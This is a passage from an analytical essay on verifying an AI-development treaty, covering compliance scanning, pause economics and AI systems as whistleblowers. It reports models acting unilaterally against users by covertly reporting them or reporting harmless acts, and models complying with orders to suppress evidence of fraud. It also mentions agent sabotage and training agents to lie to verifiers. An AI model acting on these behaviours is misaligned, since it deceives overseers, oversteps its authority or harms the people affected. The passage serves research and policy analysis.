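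*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, reports that the safeguards affected 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organizations. It objects that far more customers would worry about secret interference than would experience it, and that they would blame it for any strange answer. A treaty could avoid some of this worry if the rules were public and users were told when a request was refused. Scher considers the scanning fairly easy to add. Proving to outsiders that it covers every relevant cluster is difficult, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

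**Unexplained gains.** If a treaty froze both compute and research, new models should stop getting better. A model that suddenly scored much higher than its predecessors would suggest that someone had broken a rule, even if no one had reported it. Scher says such a result could justify an investigation but not prove a breach. This method also requires access to the model, so it can't detect a project that is entirely secret.

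These instruments would cost more than a whistleblower program, which may affect whether a treaty survives. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At the start, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, because its stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example, both countries gain enough from cooperating to cover the cost of the necessary monitoring only until about month 19. Halving that cost extends this to about month 32, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

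These dates rest on illustrative assumptions, but the direction seems right. If automation removes the easiest human sources, the verifier has to rely more on the harder ones. It also needs answers quickly. Most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which could be too late if the rival needs only six months.

### AI systems that report violations

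*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes training the AI systems that already work inside AI companies to report misconduct, internally or to an outside body. These systems read code, logs and messages that few employees see, and they have no careers to risk by reporting. In one example, an agent working to speed up a training program discovers that the user who assigned the job has given an outside account access to unreleased models, and it reports the user without telling them.

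Some models have done something like this in tests without any such training. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that has one AI system test another in simulated situations. In Anthropic's whistleblowing experiments with Petri, researchers placed models in fictional organizations, gave them routine tasks such as summarizing documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Another model then scored how strongly each model tried to expose the wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at about 0.8, and GPT-5 lowest, at about 0.25.

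When the instructions no longer gave the models freedom to act independently, every model's score fell to its lowest level or close to it, and GPT-5's dropped below 0.05. Models were also less likely to report wrongdoing when the organization's leaders weren't involved. In a treaty violation the leaders probably would be involved, but they would also control the instructions.

In other tests, models were sometimes inconsistent or even helped the wrongdoer. *Why Did My Model Do That* describes a test in which a model had to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar and came across a document showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance and targeting. Sometimes the model added a warning to investors, sometimes it refused the task, and sometimes it simply improved the email.

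*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were told to suppress evidence of fraud and violence to protect a company's profits. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused. GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model GLM 4.7 always complied, while Gemini 2.5 Pro complied eight times out of ten and Gemini 3 Pro nine. All of these models now have successors, so the scores matter less than the differences between developers, which mean that a violator could choose a model that helps.

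AI models that can report violations may also raise false alarms. Some of the models in Anthropic's tests tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic concluded that they might be following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm, and that such reporting generally isn't appropriate for current systems, which often lack full context. Even if only one in 10,000 agent tasks led to a mistaken report, a treaty body would receive 3,650 such reports a year from a single lab that ran 100,000 tasks a day.

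*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes screening reports to deal with this. A report would count as whistleblowing only if the agent had privileged access to the information, made a real allegation against its producer, and didn't contradict reliable evidence such as logs. It would normally go to the company's compliance department first, and to an independent auditor or regulator if the matter was urgent or the company failed to act. A treaty would need to drop that first step, because the compliance department may answer to the violator.

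An AI that could report a violation works inside the organization it might have to report, and may be under that organization's control. Slavkovik and colleagues note that an agent's producer can monitor and modify its behavior and internal workings, which no employer can do to an engineer. Developers already have reasons to make their models less likely to blow the whistle. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, which calls whistleblowing unintended and advises customers not to put the model in situations likely to provoke it.

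*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. An agent that refused to do banned research would be more useful than one that reported it afterwards. But the verifier would still have to confirm that the state's chips were running only treaty-following agents.

A model's reporting or refusal would therefore be most reliable when the violator doesn't control the model, as when a small group rents one over the internet from a company in another country. A state with its own models could train them not to report or refuse before it started cheating. An observer separate from the agent doing the work might be harder to remove. Earlier studies had found that people ask AI agents for profitable misconduct more readily than they ask other people, and that the agents comply more readily. In *Whistleblowers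 can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues tested third-party observers in a game where dishonest reports of die rolls could cost a charity money, and concluded that whistleblowers can contain the harm. A small laboratory game is weak evidence about states, but a verifier could run its own monitoring model on a computer that the monitored state can't alter.

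A verifier could also question the party's AI agents directly, as it would employees. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted its sabotage when researchers asked, though that is one model in one experiment. A party that expected such questions could train its agents to give false answers, but the engineers who did that training would know what they were hiding and from whom, and could become witnesses themselves.
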